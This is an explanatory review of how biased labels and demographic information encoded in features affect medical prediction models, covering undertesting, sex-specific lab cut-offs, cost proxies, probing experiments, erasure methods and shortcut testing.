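A label records something that happened in the health system. "Diabetes" in a record usually means that a doctor ordered a blood test, the result crossed a limit and someone entered a code. "Severe heart disease" may mean that a surgeon operated. These events depend on who the patient is as well as on the disease, so the same label can indicate different degrees of illness in a man and a woman, or in a rich patient and a poor one.

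### Untested patients filed as healthy

Laboratory results are a convenient source of labels because a program can extract them from records that doctors would need years to review. But many patients never had the test, and developers often count them as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that developers do this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction whom doctors already suspect of having the disease.

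Suppose a disease affects 10% of men and 10% of women, and doctors test 80% of the sick men but only 50% of the sick women. The test is always right.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick | 100 | 100 |
| Sick and tested, so labelled sick | 80 | 50 |
| Sick but untested, so labelled healthy | 20 | 50 |
| Recorded prevalence | 8% | 5% |

A model fitted to these labels will predict an average risk of 8% for men and 5% for women. Developers usually check a model's calibration, for example by checking that about 8% of patients with a predicted risk of 8% have the label. This model will pass because the patients in the test set are labelled the same way, but it underestimates men's risk by a fifth and women's by half.

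Error rates calculated from these labels are misleading too. A perfect model would flag all 200 sick patients and nobody else, but 20 of the men and 50 of the women it flagged would be counted as false alarms, giving false positive rates of 2.2% and 5.3%. A model that reproduced the labels would miss half of the sick women but appear to make no mistakes, so a hospital that compared the two models using these labels would choose it over the perfect one.

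Chang and colleagues call a difference in testing rates between groups disparate censorship, because no one knows whether an untested patient has the condition. They distinguish it from undertesting, where patients in one group are less likely to be tested than patients in another group at the same risk. Undertesting can occur even when testing rates are equal. For example, if women were at higher risk than men and doctors tested 30% of each, women would be undertested.

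According to the paper, undertesting does not make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another if both groups have the same mix of inputs and the disease depends on those inputs in the same way. In the example above, a model that could not tell men from women would underestimate both equally, predicting an average of 6.5% for each.

If one group has more risk factors than the other, the effect of undertesting depends on which group doctors undertest. In the team's simulation of patients with ten invented characteristics, undertesting the high-risk group opened a gap between the groups that grew as more of that group's cases went unrecorded. When the low-risk group was undertested, the groups' AUROCs differed by at most 0.01, even if the labels missed nearly all of that group's cases, because most sick patients were in the high-risk group and the model could learn from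 them.

In the last situation, the disease presents differently in the two groups. There is still no gap if doctors choose whom to test by the signs that matter in each group, because the patients they miss will be the least ill. But if a heart condition causes more breathlessness in women and doctors mainly test patients with chest pain, they will miss some women at very high risk, and the model will learn to rank women in the wrong order.

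These results assume a perfect test and concern only ranking. A model can rank women correctly among themselves and still estimate their risk at half its true value. This matters when a hospital applies the same threshold to women and men.

Measured differences in testing are much smaller than the 30 points in the example. *Short-Term Outcomes and Sex-Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* covers 64,404 patients in Western Australia. Staff tested 44.9% of the men and 43.1% of the women for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Women got their first test about four minutes later than men on average. *Unequal Relief* cites an analysis of US survey data from 2014 to 2018 in which women with chest pain waited longer than men and were less likely to get an electrocardiogram.

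Such figures don't show whether similar patients get similar tests. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, checked this for Black and White emergency patients at two US hospitals. At the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC-IV, White patients were 9.1 percentage points more likely to get a blood count. When the team compared only patients of the same age, sex, complaint and urgency, the gap shrank to 1.7 points. Black patients were 2.1 points more likely to get a troponin test. Most of the original gap in blood counts therefore came from differences in those characteristics, and the direction of the remaining gap depended on the test. The same method would work for men and women, but it wouldn't measure the gap in testing among people who have the disease, which is the gap that determines the labels.

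### One cut-off for both sexes

Patients who do get tested can still receive unequal labels if laboratories use one limit for everyone. The limit for troponin is unusually hard to set. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), the international criteria for diagnosing a heart attack, states that the diagnosis has no gold standard independent of troponin. Experts therefore set the limit at the level that 99% of people without known heart disease stay below. A diagnosis also requires the level to rise or fall between tests.

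Women generally have lower troponin than men. *Adoption of high-sensitivity cardiac troponin for risk stratification* gives upper limits of 34 nanograms per litre for men and 16 for women on one test, and 16 and 9 on another. A limit calculated from both sexes together lies in between. If a hospital uses 25 for everyone on the first test, a woman with a level of 20 will count as normal, although fewer than one in 100 healthy women have a level that high. A man with a level of 30 will count as abnormal, although this is within the male range. If a developer uses these results as labels, "positive" will indicate a greater departure from normal in women than in men.

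According to *Using higher cut-off values to diagnose acute myocardial infarction*, the High-STEACS study of 48,282 patients found that a sensitive test with separate limits for women and men identified 42% more women with heart muscle injury and 6% more men. The men's limit is higher than a shared limit would be, so it can't explain the increase among men. That increase probably reflects a comparison with an older, less sensitive test, which would also explain part of the 42% increase among women.

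The review *High-Sensitivity Troponin* describes a 2022 study that set separate limits for the change between two troponin tests, 14 for men and 11 for women. These limits worked well for diagnosis but had no significant effect on treatment or prognosis. Developers still need to know which limits a hospital used and when it changed them, because the same label means different things before and after the change.

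The same problem occurs with liver tests. ALT is an enzyme that damaged liver cells release. The American College of Gastroenterology's 2017 guideline sets the upper limit of the healthy range at 29 to 33 units per litre for men and 19 to 25 for women. With a single limit of 40 for both, a woman's level could be well above her healthy range and not be flagged as high.

The Indian Liver Patient Dataset, which is public and has been used to build many published models, contains blood results for 583 people, of whom 416 have liver disease and 142 are women. Researchers who rebuilt four common types of model on it reached overall accuracies of 71% to 79%, similar to earlier reports. All four models missed a larger share of the women with liver disease than of the men with it. The difference was 21 percentage points for random forests and 24 for logistic regression, the two methods earlier researchers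 had rated most effective. When the team trained on equal numbers of men and women, using only the five most informative inputs, the gap was still 10 to 23 points.

The exact size of this gap is uncertain because each test included only about 40 women. It also doesn't account for women whose disease doctors overlooked. If a woman with liver disease had blood test results that looked normal enough for doctors to dismiss, the file would list her as healthy, and a model that predicted she was healthy would be counted as correct.

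A cut-off applied to a score can have a similar effect. In the United States, patients with a MELD score below 15 have the lowest priority for a liver transplant, so hospitals typically avoid putting them on the waiting list. *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) found that among Stanford patients below this cut-off, 2.07% of the women died, compared with 1.21% of the men. The margins of error overlap widely, so this is weak evidence of a real difference. A difference is plausible, though, because the score includes creatinine, which tends to be lower in women. If a developer used "on the waiting list" as a label for severe liver disease, some very ill women would be labelled as mild cases.

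### Symptoms and how doctors read them

Someone has to decide what the patient's symptoms mean before any test. *Gender disparities in coronary artery disease* summarises a meta-analysis of more than a million people with a heart attack or a closely related emergency. Women's odds of chest pain were 0.67 times men's, and their odds of shortness of breath were 1.22 times men's.

Odds ratios can make these differences sound larger than they are. If 80% of men with a heart attack had chest pain, an odds ratio of 0.67 would mean that 73% of women did. Most patients of both sexes would still have chest pain, so differences in symptoms can explain only some of the missed diagnoses.

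Stronger evidence comes from *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis*, which used 20 years of data from NHANES, an American health survey. Participants answered a standard questionnaire about angina, chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. Among those whose answers suggested angina, women were significantly less likely than men to have already been diagnosed with coronary artery disease. The difference was also present among people who later died of cardiac causes, which makes it less likely that doctors diagnosed fewer women simply because women's chest pain more often has another cause. The questionnaire is based on classic symptoms and misses more women than men, so the true difference may be larger.

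In the Western Australian study, women who had one of the outcomes tracked for 30 days were 72 on average, while the men were 66. A doctor may attribute a 72-year-old's tiredness or breathlessness to old age, whatever the patient's sex. Some missed diagnoses that appear to result from a patient's sex may therefore result from age, and researchers can't separate the two effects in a dataset without exact ages.

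### Cost and treatment as stand-ins for need

Developers sometimes use a proxy as the label because nobody records what they want to predict, such as how much care a patient needs. In a well-known example, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra support. The model predicted patients' future costs. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Correcting this disparity in the scores would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

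The same reasoning applies to income and place of residence. Two men may have equally severe heart failure, but one sees a specialist eight times a year at $300 a visit, while the other lives far from the clinic, loses pay when he takes time off, and goes twice. Their annual costs are $2,400 and $600, so the second man looks healthier. If he then spends a week in intensive care, his costs will be far higher than the first man's and he will look sicker. A model can predict both men's costs correctly and still be a poor guide to which of them needs help.

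Treatment is also a tempting proxy for how ill a patient is, since doctors usually reserve major procedures for serious illness. *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (Veenhuizen and O'Malley, 2026) reviewed 41 papers from 2018 to 2023, 26 of them from the United States, on whether men and women get the same treatment. Of the 38 that analysed past patient records, 33 found a statistically significant difference in treatment, as did 25 of the 29 that adjusted for other differences between patients.

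| Treatment | Women's odds relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Opening a blocked heart artery (two studies, adjusted) | 0.60 and 0.69 |
| Liver transplant (two studies, adjusted) | 0.78 and 0.85 |
| Clozapine for schizophrenia that resists other drugs (adjusted) | 0.66 |
| Referral for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease (unadjusted) | 0.51 |
| Deep brain stimulation once referred (unadjusted) | 0.94, not significant |
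| Drugs for dementia (adjusted) | 1.71 |

An odds ratio of 0.60 means that if half of the men had a blocked artery opened, 37.5% of comparable women would. If men's and women's disease was equally severe, a developer who treated this procedure as a sign of severe heart disease would label too few women as severe cases. The same approach with dementia drugs would label too many women as severe cases, so developers have to check the direction of the error for each treatment.

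The reasons for the differences are mostly unknown, because few of the papers mentioned guidelines that recommend different treatment for men and women. Veenhuizen and O'Malley don't attribute the differences to discrimination. Patients' own choices explain some of the differences. Among patients who did not go on to have deep brain stimulation, women were more likely than men to have decided against it. Other differences may come from the people making the decision. In a study of advanced heart failure treatments, medical teams that worked well together were more likely to allocate the treatments to women, while teams that worked badly together favoured men.

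The count of 33 out of 38 probably overstates how often treatment differs. The search terms included "sexism", "gender bias" and "sex disparities", so a paper that found no difference and did not discuss the subject was less likely to turn up. Thirteen of the 38 papers did not describe patients' other illnesses, which could explain some differences. The review also contradicts itself in places, for instance on whether obese girls or boys are more likely to be screened for diabetes. Because the papers relied on medical records, the review treats all their results as differences in administrative sex and could draw no conclusions about gender.

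### Outcomes that require follow-up

Some labels can't be assigned until weeks or months after the patient has gone home. About a quarter of the 690 clinical decision instruments that Obra and colleagues reviewed use outcomes of this kind, and poorer patients are often harder to reach for follow-up. The effect on the labels depends on how researchers handle the patients they can't reach.

Suppose 10% of well-off patients and 10% of poor patients have a stroke within three months, and researchers reach 95% of the well-off patients and 70% of the poor ones by phone. If they assume everyone else is fine, they record strokes in 9.5% of the well-off patients and 7% of the poor ones. If they leave out the patients they couldn't reach, both rates stay at 10%, as long as having a stroke doesn't affect whether a patient answers the phone. It probably does, because a patient who has had a stroke may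 be in another hospital or dead.

Obra and colleagues report that the developers of the HEART Score, which doctors use for chest pain, excluded patients without follow-up, while the developers of a modified stroke scale filled in assumed values for them. Other teams look up outcomes in a database, which avoids phone calls but can miss people who move or change doctors.

### What wrong labels do to a model

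In real data, nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. Researchers therefore measure the harm from wrong labels by corrupting some that they trust and comparing the resulting models. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, using 192,090 mammograms from four American hospitals. Radiologists had graded the breast tissue from A (mostly fatty) to D (mostly dense), and the team trained a neural network to separate A and B from C and D.

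They then chose one group of images at a time and relabelled 30% of its category C patients as "not dense", changing the label on every image from those patients. They picked category C because radiologists are more likely to confuse C with B than to mistake extremely dense tissue for fatty tissue.

The team grouped the images by the maker of the mammography machine (Hologic, GE or Fujifilm). A separate model could identify the maker with an AUROC of 1.00, so the groups were fully separable. For comparison, the team also divided the images at random into three equal groups, which no model could tell apart (AUROC 0.50). They set the cut-off so that the model flagged 10% of the "not dense" images in a validation set, which is a set of images kept aside for such choices. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels.

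The table shows the model's sensitivity in the affected group. In every case, the team measured it against the correct labels.

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
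| Hologic | 89% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

When the wrong labels affected a small, recognisable group, almost all the harm fell on that group. The model learned that dense tissue in Fujifilm images was often labelled "not dense", so it gave those images lower scores. Many dense Fujifilm images then fell below the cut-off, which had hardly moved because 97% of the images came from other machines. Using correct labels for validation did little to reduce the harm.

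When the model couldn't recognise the affected group, it lowered its scores for dense tissue in all the images. When the validation labels were correct, the team chose a lower cut-off and sensitivity barely changed. When one group's validation labels were wrong, sensitivity fell to about 83% in all three random groups, including the two whose labels were correct.

Sensitivity for Hologic images fell to 51.8% mainly because of the cut-off. The dataset has about 96,000 images that are truly not dense. Relabelling 30% of Hologic's category C as not dense adds about 23,000 dense images to this group, making 119,000. The cut-off may flag only 10% of the group, or 11,900 images, so even a perfect model could flag only about half of the 23,000. The team chose the relabelled patients at random, so their images look like any others in category C. A cut-off high enough to exclude half of them therefore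 also excludes about half of the correctly labelled ones. Sensitivity also fell for the other two makers, to 84.4% for Fujifilm and 82.8% for GE.

The experiment kept the share of wrong labels at 30%, so the larger groups had far more of them, with about 23,000 for Hologic but fewer than 700 for Fujifilm. The effect of a group's size therefore can't be separated from the effect of the total number of errors. Stanley and colleagues also assumed that the original grades were correct and tested errors in only one direction. A machine's maker is not a patient characteristic, so the results apply to sex or age only to the extent that a model can detect these in the image.

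Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report a similar experiment. In one group of patients, such as women or people aged 60 and over, they relabelled 25% of the sick patients as healthy. In chest X-rays, where sex and age are easy to recognise, accuracy for the mislabelled group generally fell more when the group was easier to recognise. They found no significant loss of accuracy for sex in retinal photographs, or for sex or age in skin photographs, where these characteristics are harder to recognise. Those datasets are also much smaller, so a real loss would be harder to detect.

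### When label bias can be detected

The label column alone can't reveal the bias, because recorded rates of 8% in men and 5% in women would look the same if women actually had the disease less often. Jones and Glocker point out that any method for measuring bias relies on assumptions from outside the data.

If a dataset records "untested" separately from "negative", a developer can compare testing rates between similar men and women. Chang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that researchers could also estimate how high a patient's risk has to be before doctors order the test, and see whether this differs by group. A rougher check is to compare the share of tests that are positive in each group. If doctors test women only when they are fairly sure of the diagnosis, a larger share of the women's tests should be positive.

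In the Western Australian study, the first troponin test was positive for 12.0% of the men and 8.7% of the women, calculated from the study's counts (its table gives 13.8% for women, which doesn't match them). These rates give no sign that women had to be more obviously ill than men to get a test. But if the hospitals used the same troponin limit for both sexes, that alone would make fewer women test positive, which could hide a bias in who was tested.

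An outcome that doesn't depend on the doctor's original decision is more convincing. Examples are the deaths in the angina study and patients' own reports of their conditions, which Zink and colleagues compared with medical records. But deaths happen too late to be useful for a new dataset and don't help with conditions that rarely kill, and patients can only report illnesses they know about.

Another solution is to have experts relabel some of the data. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used 1,506 breast MRI scans, each with one tumour outline by expert radiologists and one by a program. The program's outlines were less accurate for younger women. They trained a model on the experts' outlines, using equal numbers of women from three age groups, and scored its overlap with each set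 of outlines from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.040 when the model was scored against the experts' outlines and 0.056, or 40% larger, when it was scored against the program's.

They call this a "biased ruler". Here it made the model look more unfair than it was, whereas in the testing example the labels hid unfairness, so an auditor can't tell from the measured gap alone whether the true gap is larger or smaller. When the team trained a model on the program's outlines instead, the true gap grew to 0.066. Even the model trained on expert outlines did worse for younger women, so inaccurate labels were only part of the cause.

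Without any expert labels, an auditor can look for suspicious ones. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, adapted a method called confident learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. Split the images into parts. Train a model on all but one part, use it to predict the outlines in that part, and repeat until every image has a prediction.
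2. Mark each pixel where the model confidently disagrees with the label. "Confidently" means that the model's probability for its answer is at least as high as its average for pixels that have that label.
3. Compare the share of marked pixels between groups, and check whether the labels in one group tend to be drawn too wide or too tight.

Disagreement between the model and the labels is only a proxy for label error, because a group may also have many disagreements when its images are difficult and the model makes more mistakes. On a real collection of skin photographs with one outline per image, the team could not attribute the differences between lighter and darker skin to label error alone. The method is also likely to miss errors that affect nearly all of a group's labels in the same way. If the model can recognise the group, it will learn the error and its predictions will match the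 labels.

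## How models read sex, age and income from medical data

Developers who want a model to treat men and women alike sometimes delete the sex column before training. The remaining data usually still indicates a patient's sex because sex, like age and income, affects many other parts of it. A prescription for the contraceptive pill or a visit to an antenatal clinic indicates a patient's sex. A chest X-ray shows breast tissue, the size of the ribcage and wear on the spine, so it contains clues to both sex and age.

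A model can infer a patient's sex, age or income by combining many weak clues. Suppose a measurement is on average one standard deviation higher in men than in women and follows a bell curve of the same width in both. A model using only this measurement to tell men from women would have an AUROC of 0.76. With four such measurements that vary independently, the AUROC would be 0.92, and with nine it would be 0.98. Even a small medical image has tens of thousands of pixels, so it may contain many such clues.

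### Probing a trained model

A neural network converts an image into lists of numbers, called features, and calculates its prediction from the last of these lists. Researchers use a probe to find out whether the features reveal an attribute such as sex:

1. Freeze a trained model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run each scan through it and save the features from one layer, often several hundred numbers per scan.
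3. Fit a small classifier, the probe, to predict the attribute from these numbers. Logistic regression is a common choice.
4. Test the probe on patients who weren't used to fit it.
5. Compare the result with two reference points: a guess made without the image, and a network trained from the start to predict the attribute.

The first step matters because an unfrozen network could learn to recognise sex during the test itself.

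Brown and colleagues trained a model to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, then probed its features for patients' age. The probe's estimates were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The effusion model's features therefore revealed something about age, but much less than the X-rays contain.

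Foundation models often retain more demographic information. These large networks are trained on huge image collections without a particular diagnosis in mind, and developers then add a small classifier for each task. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) probed three of them on CheXpert images and recovered sex with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00. The 0.98 came from DINOv2, a general-purpose model trained on ordinary photographs. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports that probes on five models recovered sex from brain scans with a balanced accuracy of 0.68 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of women and men classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

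### Anatomy or scanner settings

A probe doesn't show which part of the image reveals an attribute. The information could come from the patient's body, or from the scanner if different hospitals scan different kinds of people. In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) used software to separate each scan into an anatomy image, which preserves the brain's shape, and a contrast code, which mainly reflects the scanner's settings. They then trained models on each.

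With three datasets combined, models predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.96 from the full scans, 0.96 from the anatomy images and 0.78 from the contrast codes. When models were trained on one dataset and tested on another, balanced accuracy was between 0.61 and 0.89 for the anatomy images, and between 0.50 and 0.59 in five of six cases for the contrast codes. Most of the information about sex therefore seems to come from anatomy, while the part linked to scanner settings is specific to each dataset. The contrast codes still predicted the volume inside the skull fairly well, so they weren't completely separated from anatomy.

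Their age results show why a probe's error should be compared with a baseline. In one of the datasets, the model that used full scans was off by 2.7 years on average. Everyone in that dataset was between 23 and 36, with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. If their ages roughly followed a bell curve, guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of about 2.8 years.

### Insurance type in normal chest X-rays

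Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, trained networks to distinguish publicly from privately insured patients, even though income has no obvious appearance on a scan. They used only frontal images that were labelled "no finding", showed no tubes or devices, and came from patients under 65. This left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert.

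The best of three types of network predicted patients' insurance from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. The other two scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Even the best scores are too low to determine any one patient's insurance, but a model trained on thousands of patients could still use the signal.

Chen and colleagues ran several controls:

- When they assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUROC fell to about 0.5.
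- Simpler models that received only age group, sex and race reached at most 0.59.
- When they trained only on White patients, the best network still scored 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR. On CheXpert, where this left about 2,500 training images, it scored 0.65.
- Blanking out any one-ninth of the image hardly changed the result, so the network wasn't relying on a single spot such as a printed marker.

These controls make it unlikely that sex and race explain the result, but they don't rule out other explanations, such as age. The simpler models received age only as under 40, 40 to 49, or 50 to 64, whereas a network can estimate it more precisely from the image. The 0.59 may therefore understate how much demographic variables contribute.

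The direction of the X-ray beam is another possible explanation. The study combined images taken from the back with images taken from the front, which include the bedside X-rays of the sickest patients. If publicly insured patients more often arrive as emergencies, beam direction alone would partly separate the insurance groups.

Equipment could have a similar effect. The researchers argue that equipment can't be the whole explanation, because the result was strongest in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single hospital. This is a weak argument, since one hospital can have different machines in its emergency department and outpatient clinic. The MIMIC-CXR training set was also almost six times as large as the CheXpert one, which could explain the stronger result.

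Finally, the public group included people under 65 on Medicare, who mostly qualify through long-term disability or kidney failure. These patients may look less healthy even on X-rays labelled "No finding", which means only that the labelling program found none of the listed abnormalities in the report. Chen and colleagues suggest that stress, nutrition and poor access to care leave traces in bone and soft tissue. This is possible, but a convincing test would compare patients of the same age and health, X-rayed from the same direction on the same machine. The study also didn't test whether a model that diagnoses disease would use the information.

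### When models rely on age or sex

*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network would use sex to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. The researchers first confirmed that networks could recognise sex from brain MRI scans, with F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.94 out of 1. An F1 score combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that group.

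They then trained networks on deliberately skewed data to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from healthy people. For example, most of the training scans with Alzheimer's might come from one sex and most of the healthy scans from the other, with the pattern reversed in the test data. Performance dropped, mainly in recognising Alzheimer's, whereas a network that relied only on signs of the disease would be little affected. Accuracy generally fell for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were rare in training.

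Maps of the brain regions that influenced the networks gave some further support. The regions that became more important after skewed training tended to be those used to recognise sex, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. But both sets of changes were measured against the same baseline map, which can itself create a correlation. A test that allowed for this confirmed the link in only one of the two sex experiments. The study shows that networks use sex when it helps predict the diagnosis in the training data, but it does not show how much Alzheimer's models trained on ordinary data do so.

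A model can also seem to rely on brain data when age and sex would predict just as well. In *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, Raimondo, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict seven self-reported sleep traits, such as insomnia, snoring and daytime naps, from 4,677 brain measurements for each of 28,088 UK Biobank participants. Balanced accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.59.

They then trained the same algorithms on age and sex alone, which predicted most traits about as well as brain measurements did. Brain measurements were better for sleep duration, while age and sex were better for daytime naps and for how easily people get up in the morning. The last result isn't surprising, because people who found getting up easy and those who found it hard differed in age by 0.58 standard deviations. If ages followed bell curves, age alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC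 of about 0.66.

Similar performance doesn't prove that the brain models relied on age and sex. Raimondo and colleagues therefore tested whether the predictions were related to age and sex among people with the same sleep trait. They found a relationship for every trait except being a morning or evening person. A further test indicated that age and sex didn't fully account for any of the models. Comparing a brain model with one that uses only age and sex is still worth doing first, since it needs only two columns of data.

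### Presence, use and harm

Researchers often treat a successful probe as evidence of an unfair model. That combines three claims, each of which needs its own test.

| Claim | How to test it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute is present in the features | Fit a probe | Whether predictions depend on it |
| The model uses the attribute | Remove it from the features, refit the final classifier and measure the change | Whether the use is medically justified |
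| Its use harms someone | Compare each group's errors with and without the attribute, using reliable labels | Errors with other causes, such as too few patients in a group |

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured all three on 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. They studied 24 patient attributes, including age, sex and 20 illnesses, and ten labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. To test how much the classifier used each attribute, they removed one attribute at a time, refitted the classifier and recorded how far its AUROC fell. For sex, removal roughly amounts to shifting the features so that men and women have the same averages.

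| Attribute | How well a probe recovered it | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.77 | 0.018 |
| Age | 56% of variation explained | 0.012 |

Sex was far easier to predict from the features than heart failure, but removing sex made almost no difference, which makes sense because sex is only weakly associated with most of these ten findings. The strength of an attribute's association with the label explained about half of the variation in how much performance fell after removal. How well the probe predicted the attribute explained less than one additional percentage point.

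A model's use of an attribute was also separate from its unequal performance across groups. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, overall AUROC fell by 0.026, but the differences in AUROC between the sexes and between age groups didn't shrink on average.

### Erasing age and missed diagnoses in younger patients

Askari and Golnari found that removing demographic information reduced inequality in underdiagnosis, the share of images with disease that a model labels "no finding". They used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together from the features of CheXpert images, then trained small neural networks on the altered features. LEACE changes features so that no linear classifier, such as logistic regression, can recover the chosen attributes from them.

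BiomedCLIP is a foundation model trained on biomedical images and captions. Before erasure, the networks that used its features underdiagnosed patients under 40 more often than those aged 60 to 80, with a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points, and the gap for patients aged 40 to 60 fell from 8.6 points to 3.5. With RAD-DINO, a version of DINOv2 adapted to chest X-rays, the gap for patients under 40 fell less, from 13.6 points to 10.1. Overall AUROC fell by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

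Erasure didn't help everyone. With BiomedCLIP, underdiagnosis among patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points lower than in the 60-to-80 group to 3.5 points higher. These estimates come from only three training runs. Askari and Golnari also erased three attributes at once, so the improvement in age gaps can't be credited to erasing age alone, although that is the most likely explanation.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether removing age makes a model fairer. Kim and colleagues compared AUROCs, which don't depend on a decision threshold, while the other study measured underdiagnosis, which does. If a model gives young patients lower scores than old ones, removing age can eliminate that difference without changing the ranking within either group.

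In the earlier example of 400 sick and 1,600 healthy patients, the model caught 90% of sick old patients and 60% of sick young ones at a shared threshold, although its AUROC was 0.86 in both groups. If erasure moved both groups' scores to the midpoint between them and the threshold stayed the same, the model would catch 78% of the sick patients in each group. The AUROC within each group would still be 0.86, but the AUROC for everyone together would fall from 0.88 to 0.86, a drop similar to the one with BiomedCLIP.

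The gap would disappear, but the model would catch 311 of the 400 sick patients, down from 330. It would find 18 more of the young patients and miss 37 more of the old ones, while false alarms would fall only from 370 to 355. A smaller gap can come with more missed diagnoses, so an auditor needs to see each group's rates as well as the difference between them.

Erasure is also incomplete. Suppose a feature is near −1 or +1 equally often in men and near 0 in women. Its average is 0 in both sexes, so a method that equalises averages does not change it, but a neural network could easily use it to infer sex. After LEACE, a probe with one extra layer still recovered sex from RAD-DINO features with an AUROC of 0.994. A developer who checks erasure only with logistic regression could wrongly conclude that the features no longer encode sex.

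### Shortcut testing

Instead of trying to delete an attribute, Brown and colleagues vary how much of it a model learns, and see whether the model's fairness changes with it. They call this shortcut testing. For age and effusion, it works as follows:

1. Add a second output to the network, so that it predicts age as well as effusion from the same features.
2. Train many versions. In some, the age output pushes the features to contain more information about age, and in others it pushes them to contain less.
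3. Probe each version to measure how much its features reveal about age.
4. Measure how much its sensitivity and false positive rate change with patients' age.
5. Check whether the versions that contain more information about age are also the more unequal ones.

They trained 125 versions for effusion. The versions that contained more information about age tended to be slightly less fair (rank correlation 0.22). To check the method, they removed some patients from the training data so that those with effusion were 11 years older on average than those without, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they matched the ages of the two groups instead, the correlation was not significant.

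Among model versions from which a probe could estimate age equally well, to within about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the matched data and by 47% per decade after training on the skewed data. The probe results alone would not have revealed this difference.

Shortcut testing can also suggest that a model's unequal performance isn't caused by a shortcut. In a model for skin conditions, patients with acne were almost 19 years younger on average than the others, age was clearly encoded in the model's features, and the model missed acne more often in older patients. But reducing the information about age didn't consistently make the model fairer. Brown and colleagues suggest that the cause may instead be acne that looks different in older people, too few examples, or poor labels. The evidence that age wasn't a shortcut is weak, because the correlation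 between age information and unfairness was 0.18, not far below the 0.22 taken as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The method needs recorded ages, many rounds of training and enough patients of each age to measure errors reliably. It shows whether a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does. Developers can make a rougher estimate of the risk from the dataset before training a model.

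### When removal discards signs of disease

A drop in accuracy after removing an attribute does not prove that the model was using it as a shortcut. Ageing and Alzheimer's both shrink the brain, so a method that removes every trace of age from a scan may also remove evidence of the disease. Avci and colleagues similarly warn against removing anatomical differences indiscriminately.

*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) introduces a way to tell these cases apart. Each patient who has a disease is paired with a healthy patient of the same sex who is no more than two years older or younger, so age and sex no longer help to predict the diagnosis within the pairs. If removing age and sex from the features still reduces accuracy more than removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes does, the disease and the attributes probably share visible signs.

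The study applied this to six foundation models and three datasets of retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Before matching, removing age and sex reduced the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest fall, 0.09, was for glaucoma in PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect. Matching by age alone left a small loss for enlarged hearts on X-rays, which disappeared only after matching by sex too. PAPILA had only 79 pairs, which Sharma matched by age but not by sex.

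Sharma calls all 12 losses shortcuts, but applies that term to any use of age that depends on its association with the diagnosis. Glaucoma is more common in older people, so the term would also cover a model that reasonably treats age as a risk factor. PAPILA is more clearly a problem because its healthy participants are younger than its patients, which can exaggerate the link between age and glaucoma. When Sharma trained one of the models further on PAPILA, the model's AUROC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Healthy older people therefore became more likely to get high scores.

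The test can also miss a moderate overlap between the signs of a disease and those of ageing. In one check, Sharma altered the features so that diseased eyes "looked older" by half a standard deviation. Removing age and sex then reduced the AUROC by 0.125 across all patients, but by only 0.007 more than chance in the matched pairs, because the classifier could reconstruct much of the removed information from other features.

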